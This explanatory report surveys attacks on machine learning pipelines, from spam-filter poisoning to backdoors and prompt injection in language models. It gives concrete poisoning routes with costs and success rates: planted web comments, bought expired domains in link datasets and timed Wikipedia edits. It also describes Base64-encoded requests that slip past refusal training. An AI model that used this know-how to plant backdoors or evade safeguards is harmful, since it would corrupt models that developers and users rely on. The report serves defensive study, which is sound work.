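# Security of Machine Learning Pipelines: Data Poisoning, Adversarial Inputs and the Limits of Known Attack Lists

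## How a machine learning system is built, and where it can be attacked

Machine learning is a way of building software whose behaviour comes from examples. To filter junk email, a programmer could write the sorting rules by hand. With machine learning, the programmer instead collects thousands of past messages, marks each one as junk or legitimate, and runs a procedure that derives a sorting rule, called a model, from them. People who can influence the examples can therefore influence the model, and some of them have reasons to do harm.

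Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and of defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), limits the field to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of these systems, so stealing a server password falls under ordinary cybersecurity.

A machine learning pipeline is the series of steps that produce and run a model: data collection, labelling, training, evaluation, deployment and retraining. The system's attack surface is the set of points where an outsider can affect it. An email spam filter is a good first example because it is simple enough to explain in full, and people with money at stake have been attacking such filters for more than twenty years.

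### What training does

A spam filter is a function: a message goes in and a verdict comes out. Its parameters are the numbers inside the function, and training is the process that sets them. In SpamBayes, a free filter that Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, chose as their target, the parameters are scores for individual words. Suppose the training data hold S spam messages and H legitimate ones, and a word appears in s of the spam messages and h of the legitimate ones. Its raw score is

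H × s / (H × s + S × h)

If the spam filter is trained on 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, a word that appears in 450 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones gets a spam score of 0.9. The filter moves the scores of rare words towards a neutral value. To classify a new message, it combines the word scores furthest from neutral into one number between 0 and 1. By default, it treats a message at or below 0.15 as legitimate, one above 0.9 as spam, and anything in between as unsure.

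SpamBayes gets its numbers by counting. Most larger models get theirs by a search, and Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, give the general form. Take n training examples, each a message x with its label y (1 for spam, 0 for legitimate). A loss function measures how far the model's output f(x) lies from y. Training looks for the function, among those the designer allows, with the smallest average loss:

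average loss = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

If the loss is the squared error and the correct score for spam is 1, a filter that gives a spam message a score of 0.9 has a loss of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 on that message, and a filter that gives it 0.2 has a loss of 0.64. Training adjusts the parameters to make the total loss over all the examples as small as possible.

The formula has no term for who wrote an example or why, so a message from a spammer has the same weight in the average as one from the user's bank. The method also assumes that future messages will statistically resemble the training messages, which Barreno and colleagues call stationarity. Spam violates this assumption because its source and content can change hourly during a concentrated campaign, as Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen reported in *The War Against Spam*, an account of Google's mail filter.

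### One filter, from collection to retraining

Strangers write much of the data that a spam filter learns from. Anyone who has an address can send mail to it, so an organisation that trains its filter on everything its staff receive also trains it on whatever spammers send. Nelson and colleagues based their attacks on what they call the contamination assumption, that the attacker can get some messages into the training set. Their attacker may write any message body but has little say over the headers, and the victim correctly labels every attack message as spam. A user who retrains only on the filter's mistakes may still be exposed, because the attacker may be able to design messages that the current filter gets wrong.

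Gmail's labels come from recipients, who click "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". Taylor and colleagues found that these clicks provide few labels, because users report only errors and many rarely open the spam folder. Engineers therefore have to choose which unreported messages to treat as correctly sorted. If fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, most of it could end up among the examples labeled legitimate. Attackers can also corrupt the labels deliberately. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, counts at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to shift the Gmail filter by reporting masses of spam as not spam. He does not report whether these attempts changed the filter, or by how much.

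Training is harder for an outsider to reach, because the developer supplies the learning code and decides which features of a message to count. But developers use third-party libraries, often open source, so Vassilev and colleagues list control of source code among the capabilities an attacker might have. A team with no past data for a new product may also start from a model that someone else trained, as Bursztein advises, and the maker of that model then influences the result.

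Before release, the developer runs the model on messages held back from training and counts the errors. Nelson and colleagues used cross-validation. They split their collection into parts, trained on all but one, tested on the part left out, and repeated this for each part. If the held-back messages come from the same incoming mail as the training messages, an attacker who can contaminate one set can contaminate the other. Bursztein recommends a carefully chosen "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal mail, which every new version must classify accurately before launch. An outsider has much less chance to tamper with such a set, but it can only include attacks that somebody already knew about.

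Once a spam filter is deployed, spammers control the full content of the messages they send it. One spammer in Bursztein's account noticed that when an email contained the same multipart attachment several times, Gmail displayed only the last. He added an invisible first part filled with reputable domain names, so that the filter would process text that the reader never saw. A deployed system can also reveal information to attackers. For example, Google's engineers could have sorted each spam folder by score to help users find wrongly blocked mail, but Taylor and colleagues point out that this would also help spammers, who regularly test whether their messages arrive.

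Retraining feeds data from the deployed system back to the start of the pipeline. A filter has to adapt quickly from few examples to keep up with a campaign, so a few hostile examples can shift it too. Barreno and colleagues warned that continuous training may make it simpler to attack the training data, and that gradual attacks may be hard to detect.

The amount of hostile mail an attacker needs depends a lot on the goal. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes a test on a filter that retrained on its own verdicts, in which getting 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered took 341,700 one-word junk messages. Nelson and colleagues wanted to make SpamBayes unusable, which is easier than getting spam past it. They needed only 101 messages in a training set of 10,000, although each contained tens of thousands of words.

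### What changes for a language model

A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, is also a function with parameters. Its basic task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. The first stage of training needs no separate labelling step, because the label is the token that comes next in the text. Whoever writes a web page used in training therefore supplies both the examples and their labels.

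For a large language model, developers collect data by scraping text from a wide range of public sources on the web, because performance improves with the amount of data. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need about 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget, which is more text than anyone could read. Anyone who publishes online can in effect supply training data, as can anyone who buys a web domain that a dataset's list of addresses still points to. Developers then filter the scraped text to remove duplicates and unwanted material. An attacker's page has to pass these filters, but Vassilev and colleagues judge that finding poisoned data in a corpus of this size may be very difficult. The remaining text is used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

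Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant, using much less data than pretraining but of higher quality. Some people write sample answers for the model to imitate. Others compare answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences, then use its predictions as rewards when training the first. Developers may recruit many people for this work, and any of them could submit bad answers or dishonest rankings.

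A finished language model also takes input from more sources than a spam filter does. With retrieval, software finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. With tool use, software carries out what the model writes, such as a web search or a command on a computer, and adds the results to the input. A system that works through a task this way is called an agent. An agent that processes a hostile email may act on it, while a spam filter can only misfile it. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence in a retrieved document can work as a command, which is known as prompt injection.

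Different organisations often carry out these steps. The company that puts a chatbot on its website may have had no part in the crawl or the pretraining, but its chatbot inherits the weaknesses of both.

### Two meanings of "test data"

Machine learning engineers call the held-back examples on which they measure a model "test data", but security researchers often use the term for whatever a finished model receives in use. Vassilev and colleagues use both senses in the NIST taxonomy. They write that testing usually takes place before deployment, yet they use "testing data control" for an attacker's ability to alter inputs at deployment. Altering the held-back examples corrupts the measurement, so the developer may unknowingly release a bad model, whereas altering an input in use causes an error immediately. Here *evaluation data* means the held-back examples, and *test-time input* means anything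 a finished model processes.

### The first attacks and the first scheme

In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham, an early advocate of statistical spam filters, argued that spammers could not get past them by padding messages with innocent words. These words, such as friends' names or terms used at work, differ for each recipient, and the spammer has no way to know them.

Graham-Cumming, who wrote the filter POPFile, tested something close to this and presented the results at a conference at MIT in 2004. Random words failed, as Graham would have predicted, and only 0.04% of the padded messages got through. Graham-Cumming then added feedback by sending himself the same message 10,000 times, each time with different random words and a web bug, a remote image that shows the sender that a message has arrived. Whenever a message got through, he trained a second filter on its words, described as an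 "evil" filter in the BBC report that Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) excerpted. He ended with a small set of words that could get spam past POPFile, having learned from the filter's verdicts what Graham took to be secret. Graham-Cumming called the attack impractical, and a mail program that blocks remote images stops it.

Graham-Cumming discussed his attack as poisoning, but it did not depend on changing the target's training data. Barreno and colleagues' 2006 scheme first classifies attacks by whether they influence training. *Causative* attacks alter the training process by influencing the training data, while *exploratory* attacks, such as Graham-Cumming's, leave training alone and probe the finished model for inputs it gets wrong. The second axis is whether the attacker targets particular inputs or any that will serve. The third is whether the harm comes from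 hostile items getting through or from so many errors that the system becomes useless.

### Threat models and the NIST taxonomy

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, can do and knows. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid (the goal). The contractor can send the customer emails that will enter the training set of the customer's spam filter as spam (the capability), and can guess some of the words in the bid (the knowledge). Knowledge made a large difference in their simulation. With 300 attack emails, guessing 30% of a message's words was enough to change the filter's verdict on 60% of the 20 target messages.

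The NIST taxonomy of March 2025 applies the same elements to the whole field, sorting attacks by stage (training or deployment) and by the security property they violate. Its index has no separate class for attacks on evaluation data.

| Violation | What the attacker brings about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Other users lose timely and reliable service | Staff switch off a filter that keeps blocking ordinary mail |
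| Integrity | The model's output serves the attacker's purpose | A phishing message reaches the inbox |
| Privacy | Restricted information leaks out | Repeated queries reveal whether a certain email was in the training data |
| Misuse (generative systems only) | A user gets round limits that the owner set | A chatbot gives instructions that its developer trained it to refuse |

The categories do not exactly match the older ones. Nelson and colleagues classed the blocked bid as an availability attack because legitimate mail goes missing, while Vassilev and colleagues put this kind of targeted poisoning under integrity because the model errs on a few inputs the attacker chooses. Readers comparing studies from different years have to look at what the attacker did as well as the label.

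The attacker capabilities in the taxonomy include control of training data, labels, the model or its code, and test-time inputs, as well as the ability to send queries. For generative systems, they also include control of resources that the model will process in use, such as web pages. A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern. Backdoor attacks need control of both training data and test-time inputs, and Vassilev and colleagues know of no other attack that needs both. An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the system, to black-box, where the attacker can at most send queries. White-box attackers are rare in practice, but researchers study them to find out how a system performs in the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues offer the taxonomy as a starting point and don't claim that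 it lists every attack, and NIST plans to revise it every year.

Some privacy attacks steal information by querying a model. An attacker may reconstruct parts of its training data, learn whether a given record was in that data, or build a working copy of the model. This report focuses on attacks that influence a system through the data it takes in. Model theft can help with these attacks because a copy gives the attacker something close to white-box knowledge of the original, and so a better chance of designing inputs that the original will get wrong.

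## How securing a learned system differs from securing ordinary software

Engineers disagree about how much of their decades of experience securing ordinary software applies to trained models. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) describe two positions in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. The first is that attacks on models are special because they exploit rules that a machine inferred from data. The second is that only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks private records exploits a vulnerability whether it was sent to a database or a language model. The choice between these positions affects what people count as a weakness and who has to fix it.

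### Behaviour from code and behaviour from data

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the behaviour in code. A login program compares the password someone types with a stored record, and an attacker can make it accept a different password only by changing the code or the record. A model that recognises users from pictures learns to do so from training data and contains no such written comparison. In a February 2026 post, Microsoft imagines an attacker who poisons the training data of a login model so that it accepts a picture of a raccoon wearing a monocle. The picture then works as a skeleton key, although nobody has changed the program or stolen a password. Microsoft concludes that training data and model weights (parameters) need as much protection as source code.

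This also moves the trust boundary, which separates what a system's owner trusts from everything else. A company running ordinary software can draw this boundary around its own servers and the code it has chosen to install. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), a guide for security reviews at Microsoft, tells engineers to assume that attackers have already compromised both the training data and its provider. In one example, a company trains a model on oil futures data scraped from a well-known website, and attackers break into the website and change the figures. The model then learns from false data even though the company's own servers are still secure.

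### Microsoft's guidance as a method

Threat modelling means working out, preferably at the design stage, what could go wrong with a system and what to do about it. Marshall and colleagues built their version around questions because security engineers and data scientists rarely have the same skills and needed a way to talk to each other. A team asks who can contribute to its training data, and how it would attack those sources if it wanted to harm a competitor. It also asks how it would notice poisoned data, and whether it could trace a bad example to where it entered the dataset and return to an earlier model. The team then goes through a catalogue of threats, most of them with mitigations, a severity rating and a parallel from ordinary security. For example, Marshall and colleagues rate targeted poisoning as critical and compare it to a trojaned host, a computer on which an intruder has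 hidden malicious software.

In 2019 Microsoft considered data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning, because there were no standard ways to detect or mitigate it and so many models learned from uncurated public data. Its emphasis has since moved towards what a finished system reads and does. Its current guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, mentions data poisoning in a comparison table, but most of the advice concerns language models and agents. Under this guidance, teams first list what they want to protect and what the system must never do. Then they map the system as it really runs, including the outside sources it reads and the tools it can use. They treat every point where outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk.

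Teams following this guidance rank threats by impact alone and use likelihood only to choose the response, such as automatic controls for frequent failures and human review for rare, severe ones. They also assume the model will sometimes misinterpret its task, so they limit the damage it could cause, for example by giving it few permissions and having a person approve irreversible actions.

The 2019 advice is still in use. Microsoft's shorter page, *Complete AI threat modeling*, recommends treating all external inputs as untrusted and refers readers to the older guide. The emphasis probably changed because many companies now build on a model that someone else trained. The questions in the older guide are the ones to ask that model's supplier.

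### What counts as valid input

Programmers can often define valid input with a grammar, a set of rules for what is well formed, and reject everything else. A booking form, for example, can reject 31 February. Marshall and colleagues ask teams whether they have defined a well-formed input for their model, but for many models a format check gives little protection. A photograph of a stop sign with a few stickers on it is a valid image file, but *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024) recounts how small alterations of this kind have led vision systems to read stop signs as speed limits.

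*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with text. An attacker writes a harmful request in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A model that can decode the request may comply with it even if it would refuse the same request in English, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests mostly with plain text in English and other common languages. A developer could block Base64, but the attacker can switch to another encoding or a rare language, and no grammar separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

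### Where the flaw is, and who can see it

Many developers save models in pickle, a Python file format that can hold commands as well as data, so opening a malicious file can run an attacker's code. NVIDIA, in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, points out that converting the model to a safe format or switching to another framework (the software that loads and runs it) removes this risk. Converting a model with a backdoor does not remove the backdoor, because the new file contains the same weights. Villa and colleagues describe poisoned pretraining data as embedded in the model's parameters, where it persistently affects the model's behaviour.

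More training may not remove the backdoor either. Suppose a developer continues training on clean examples, none of which contains the trigger, the pattern that activates the backdoor. The model already handles these examples as well as a clean model would, so the backdoor adds nothing to the average loss described in the previous section. Reducing this loss therefore does not require changing the parameters that produce the backdoor, though changes made for other reasons may weaken it. The developer could start again from clean data, but would have to know which examples to leave out and pay for the whole training run again.

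A backdoor in a learned model is also hard to find by inspection. If a programmer hid a master password in a login program, a reviewer could find the line that checks for it. In Microsoft's raccoon example, the equivalent rule would be spread over many numbers, and no single number would reveal it. Tools for finding backdoors are starting to appear, and Microsoft has announced a scanner for language models with public weights on its *AI and agents* page. But a clean scan does not prove that a model has no backdoor, and cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, some backdoors can escape every efficient test.

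### Testing against a specification or on a sample

Testers can compare the output of ordinary software with a specification. A sorting program must return the same items in the right order, and any other result is a bug. Villa and colleagues argue that nobody can give an algorithm that defines correctness or usefulness for a general-purpose AI system. If a user asks an assistant what their next meeting is and it replies, "The one after your current meeting," the answer is correct but useless. Developers therefore sample outputs and count how many are acceptable.

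An average over a sample can miss rare failures. Suppose a model fails on one request in a million. The chance that a test of 10,000 random requests contains no failure is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.99

A service that fails on one request in a million would still produce about 2,000 failures a day if it handled two billion requests daily. Microsoft's current guidance uses the same kind of arithmetic to warn against dismissing severe risks as unlikely. The average failure rate is even less informative when someone is attacking the system, because attackers don't choose inputs at random. They can search for an input that causes a failure and reuse it.

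### Which differences are of kind

Ordinary programs also mishandle hostile data, and attackers used SQL injection to insert commands into database queries long before anyone attacked a chatbot. Cisco reports that the maintainers of the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw, have added AI-related examples to old entries such as SQL injection and code injection. The parallels in Marshall and colleagues' catalogue also suggest continuity with older attacks, since the harm to the victim often looks familiar even where the method is new.

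Attackers can also reach machine learning systems by ordinary routes. In an analysis for the security firm NCC Group, Brauchler describes a training set in a cloud storage bucket with a wrong access setting, which lets outsiders write to it and poison the model. In the oil futures example, the attackers first have to break into a website. Marshall and colleagues therefore consider ordinary protections more important than ever, and Vassilev and colleagues note that the damage from an attack may depend on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure as well as in the model. An organisation that neglects its passwords and servers will get little benefit from a sophisticated defence against poisoning.

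Several of the differences are matters of degree. Developers of ordinary software also install packages written by strangers, and a hostile package can do more immediate harm than a hostile training example because it runs as code. But a web-scale training set has far more contributors than any program has packages. Tests of ordinary software also cover a small share of possible inputs, and few programs have a complete specification. Companies also sell programs without source code, and reviewers miss bugs in code they can read.

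Learned systems lack a grammar more because of the tasks they perform than because they are learned. A spam filter with handwritten rules has no grammar for spam either. But developers tend to use machine learning where they cannot write good rules, so nearly every learned system lacks one.

Security teams have relied for decades on virus scanners that miss some viruses, so Microsoft's current guidance seems to overstate how much securing AI systems differs from securing traditional software. According to the guidance, traditional threat modelling assumes engineers can mitigate risks completely, whereas AI systems always leave some risk.

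Two differences do seem to be differences of kind. Hostile input to an ordinary program usually exploits a mistake, and once a programmer corrects the mistake, the same input is harmless. In the attack by Nelson and colleagues, SpamBayes had no such mistake to correct, because it counted words as designed. Removing the weakness would require the filter to stop learning from its mail or to learn from it differently. The second difference is that a flaw in a model's weights is not confined to a part that an engineer can replace while leaving the rest alone, which is a problem for vulnerability handling that relies on patches.

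### Whether a model weakness can have a CVE number

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known software flaw an identifier, so that vendors and users can be sure they mean the same one. Approved organisations, many of them software vendors, assign the identifiers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. An organisation deciding whether to assign an identifier must not base its decision solely on the product's use of machine learning. It should assign one whether or not a fix is available.

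This definition does not exclude models, but other rules narrow what counts as a vulnerability. The ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection" normally does not count. That could exclude many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Whether training a model to refuse is a form of detection is debatable, however. A product that someone has modified to be malicious, for example by adding a backdoor, may count.

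In practice, CVE numbers mostly go to flaws in the software around the model. One example is CVE-2024-3303, which appears in the *Common Weakness Enumeration* records of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. Attackers could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (a confidential project note) from GitLab, a software development platform. The record names GitLab as the affected product and lists 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 as the releases that fixed the flaw. The corresponding CWE entry, which CIRCL reproduces on its *CWE 1427* page, also attributes the weakness to application designs that fail to separate trusted from untrusted input.

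NVIDIA defends this practice, arguing that a model which leaks training data or misreads an altered image is working as designed, and that the application should have controlled access or caught the hostile query. It would give a model its own number only if the problem were specific to that model, so that the number helped users identify and fix it. NVIDIA makes one possible exception, for deliberately poisoned weights, because they are a distinct file that users can track.

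This argument is partly convincing, since a CVE number that only repeats that image classifiers can be fooled would help nobody. But NVIDIA's test is stricter than the CVE rules, which don't require a weakness to be unique to one product. The test also assumes that an application can use the model securely, and under the rules the numbering depends on whether that is true. Each application known to use a component insecurely gets its own number if a secure way to use it exists; otherwise, a single number covers them all.

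One secure way to use a language model is to follow Brauchler's advice and treat it as a potential attacker, denying it access to anything an attacker should not reach. An assistant built this way could not read a user's private files while also reading strangers' messages. If customers want an assistant that does both, the case for blaming only the application is weaker.

The programme has been trying to settle these questions since at least January 2025, when the CVE Board (2025) heard that a working group was drafting its position on AI. By October, the group had a draft playbook covering prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. It told the CVE Board that most issues arise in applications rather than in models.

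OpenAI (2025) has a similar policy for its own products. It assigns numbers to important, exploitable flaws in software it distributes, but generally not to flaws on its servers. It also excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements a model makes up) and asks people to report them through other channels. A weakness in the model behind ChatGPT is therefore unlikely to get a number, because the model runs on OpenAI's servers.

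In 2026 the CVE Program temporarily authorized OpenAI and Anthropic to assign additional CVE numbers, as Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* reports. These numbers are for flaws that the companies' models discover in certain software, so the pilot does not cover flaws in the models themselves.

Model weaknesses have their own catalogue, the open-source AI Vulnerability Database, but it is small. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 40 public vulnerability entries in it, all from 2022 and 2023.

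### Reporting a flaw that has no patch

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately, the vendor fixes it, and both then publish the details. The practice has developed over three decades, and *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on a reporting system for AI flaws, cites evidence that coordinated disclosure greatly speeds up patches. OpenAI's policy follows this pattern. The company asks researchers to keep a flaw private until it has a solution or "sufficient mitigation".

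A vendor can often only mitigate a weakness in a model. It can filter inputs, limit the number of queries, remove the model's access to a tool or train the model further on examples of the attack. These measures make the attack harder but don't show that the weakness is gone. If the vendor knows which training examples were hostile, it can remove them and retrain, which is why Marshall and colleagues ask whether a team can trace and quarantine its data. A vendor of ordinary software can often show that the corrected code no longer has the flaw, whereas for a model it can usually show only that the attacks it tried now succeed less often.

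Piao and colleagues examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports. They found that 36% had no public channel for them and only 18% mentioned AI at all. Among the policies that did mention AI, treatment depended heavily on the type of weakness:

| Weakness | Policies that accept reports | Policies that exclude them |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
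| Adversarial inputs | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small, and the 80% acceptance rate for adversarial inputs is based on five policies. Still, vendors clearly prefer reports of familiar harm, such as one customer reading another's data. The most common reasons for exclusion were that a report showed no real security impact or that the model was behaving as expected. Two vendors cited the lack of a patch, and OpenAI wrote that such issues "cannot be fixed directly". This conflicts with the principle in the CVE rules that a flaw should get a number even without a fix. Vendors have some reason not to pay for reports they cannot act on, but their customers might still want to know about the weakness.

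Even an accepted report may not lead to a fix. Piao and colleagues report that other researchers told several companies that a single invisible change to a text's encoding could fool their language models. Most did not fix the problem at the time. Practice has been changing since. At least 20 vendors updated the AI-related parts of their policies in 2024, and more than 15 had done so in 2025 by August.

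### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and biometric identification. Under Article 15(5), as adopted in 2024, these systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for poisoning of training data or pretrained components, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality and model flaws. Detection, response and control suit weaknesses that nobody can patch, but the article sets no maximum attack success rate. The measures must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so a provider must judge how much protection is enough and be able to defend that judgement.

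The duty does not apply yet. It was due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates that law to 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety legislation. Systems already on the market by then have a grace period, which ends in August 2030 for those intended for public authorities, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

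## How hostile data gets into training sets

Researchers who study data poisoning usually assume that an attacker can already change the training data, and they examine how much damage follows. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an outsider could get hostile examples into a large dataset at all. That depends on how the developer collects the data, because each collection method requires the attacker to have different access.

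### Public web pages

Many developers of language models start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of more than 300 billion web pages. It grows by 3 to 5 billion pages a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). The archive omits pages that require a login, so it misses much of social media.

The crawler also has to be able to read an attacker's page. Glassbridge, a network of sites that distributes Chinese state media content, mostly failed at this step, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). The text on Glassbridge's pages appears only after a browser runs a script. Common Crawl's crawler does not run scripts, so it saved the pages without their text.

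Developers filter crawled web pages and can block a whole domain they know is hostile. An attacker can avoid such a block by posting on other people's pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment left on such a page would end up in a training set.

They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of these pages, they replaced the real comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the copies through the tools used to build Dolma 3, an openly documented training corpus. The first tool extracts the main text and discards menus and other clutter, and 71.9% of the planted comments survived it. Filters for page format, language and quality then let through 5.5% of the pages that remained.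 Multiplying the three shares gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

Graf and colleagues set the attacker's target at 250 surviving documents, because that many had been enough to plant a backdoor in an earlier experiment. At a survival rate of 0.13%, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of 190,000 |
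|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | about 4,640 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | about 1,340 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | about 540 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | about 255 |

Most of the 190,000 attempts fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300 attempts. The filters evaluate each page as a whole, so a short comment benefits from the quality of the article above it. Pages with their original comments passed the filters only slightly more often than pages with planted ones, at 7.2%. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds to get past the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival.

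The estimate may be too high, because Graf and colleagues simulated the injections. To avoid harming live websites, they posted real comments only to their own copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform. On a live site, a spam filter or moderator might delete the comment, and many sites require an account. An appendix, whose page counts do not match the main sample, lists 372,883 pages with comments, of which only 84,429 (23%) accept comments without an account. If the attacker can use only those pages, the number of random pages to try rises to more than 800,000. The crawler also has to return after the comment appears, and a developer with different filters would get a different result. Still, automated software could realistically make 800,000 attempts, so the route looks practical even on the less favourable figure.

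Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini. Claims that one product was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, while strings of random characters survived in 1.2% and a backdoor trigger in 6.7%. Rewriting will probably remove an odd-looking trigger but leave a fluent false claim. Planted claims of this kind shifted the preferences of the small models that Graf and colleagues trained.

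Online advertisements failed as a way to get hostile data into training sets. An attacker can buy space on thousands of sites without their owners' approval, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. Most slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts. When they revisited 10,000 pages with a crawler that runs scripts, most of the advertisements appeared, but in separate frames that the crawler could not read as part of the page. None of the text it collected came from an advertiser.

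### Datasets published as lists of links

Many image datasets are published as lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, for example, has five billion addresses, each with a caption, and anyone who wants the images has to download them. Maintainers publish only the list because storing the images would be too expensive or would raise copyright and privacy problems. But the content at an address can change after the maintainers collect it. Carlini and colleagues use the term *split-view poisoning* for an attack that exploits this.

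When a dataset is distributed as a list of links with captions, an attacker can poison it by buying expired domains that the links point to. This takes money but no technical access. Domain names are leased, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name. The new owner then controls what every later user of the dataset downloads from that domain. The captions don't change, so the attacker looks for expired domains whose captions suit the goal.

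Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets and found expired domains for sale in all of them. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in each, or about 41,000 of the roughly 408 million images in LAION-400M. Older datasets were easier to poison because more of their domains had lapsed, but COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released in August 2022, when expired domains costing less than $1,000 in total already hosted 0.1% of its images. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, long enough for some of the first domains to expire.

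To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each one and recorded the requests. They returned an error message instead of an image, so no one received poisoned data. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. In a separate test, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified their chosen image in 60% of trials.

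The researchers also checked whether anyone had already carried out this attack by searching two datasets for domains whose owner and images had both changed. The only match in the first dataset belonged to a speculator whose server returned advertisements, and a sample from the second contained nothing that looked malicious. The search could have missed a careful attacker, but it found no evidence that the attack was common.

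Six of the ten datasets have since added cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed. The most popular download tool can now check them, but only if users switch the check on. Carlini and colleagues also list three large datasets that appeared after their paper's first release and still had no hashes.

### Encyclopedias copied at known times

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, but editors often undo vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia forbids crawling of the live site and publishes snapshots that developers use instead. An attacker who edits at a random moment will therefore probably miss the snapshot, but a hostile edit that gets into one stays there even if an editor removes it from the article a minute later.

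The attacker has to know when the snapshot will reach a particular article. At the time of the study, the English Wikipedia started its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs ran in parallel, and each worked through its share of the articles in order of their ID numbers. The whole run took nearly a day, at almost the same speed each time. Carlini and colleagues could therefore predict the moment from the previous run:

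predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time the last snapshot reached the article − start of the last snapshot)

If the last snapshot run reached an article 9 hours and 20 minutes after it began, the next run will probably take the same time to reach it. Wikipedia does not publish the time at which it copies each article, but the edit history shows that it falls between the last edit included in the snapshot and the first edit left out. Most predictions were correct to within about 30 minutes, and roughly 35% of the reversions in the study took longer than 30 minutes.

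Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of hostile edits would enter a snapshot of English Wikipedia if the attacker tried once on each article. They call this attack *frontrunning poisoning*. They made no edits, and they expect that limits on editing speed and bans on suspicious addresses would keep a real attacker well below 6.5% of the encyclopedia. But an attacker targeting a few articles could try repeatedly. Smaller Wikipedias were often easier targets, because their snapshots run faster and more predictably. Of the 35 other languages in the study, 22 had a higher rate than English, and the highest was 25.3%. Training sets in these languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia.

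Carlini and colleagues recommended copying articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot so trusted editors can remove vandalism first. By their figures, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of hostile edits caught from 50% to 90%.

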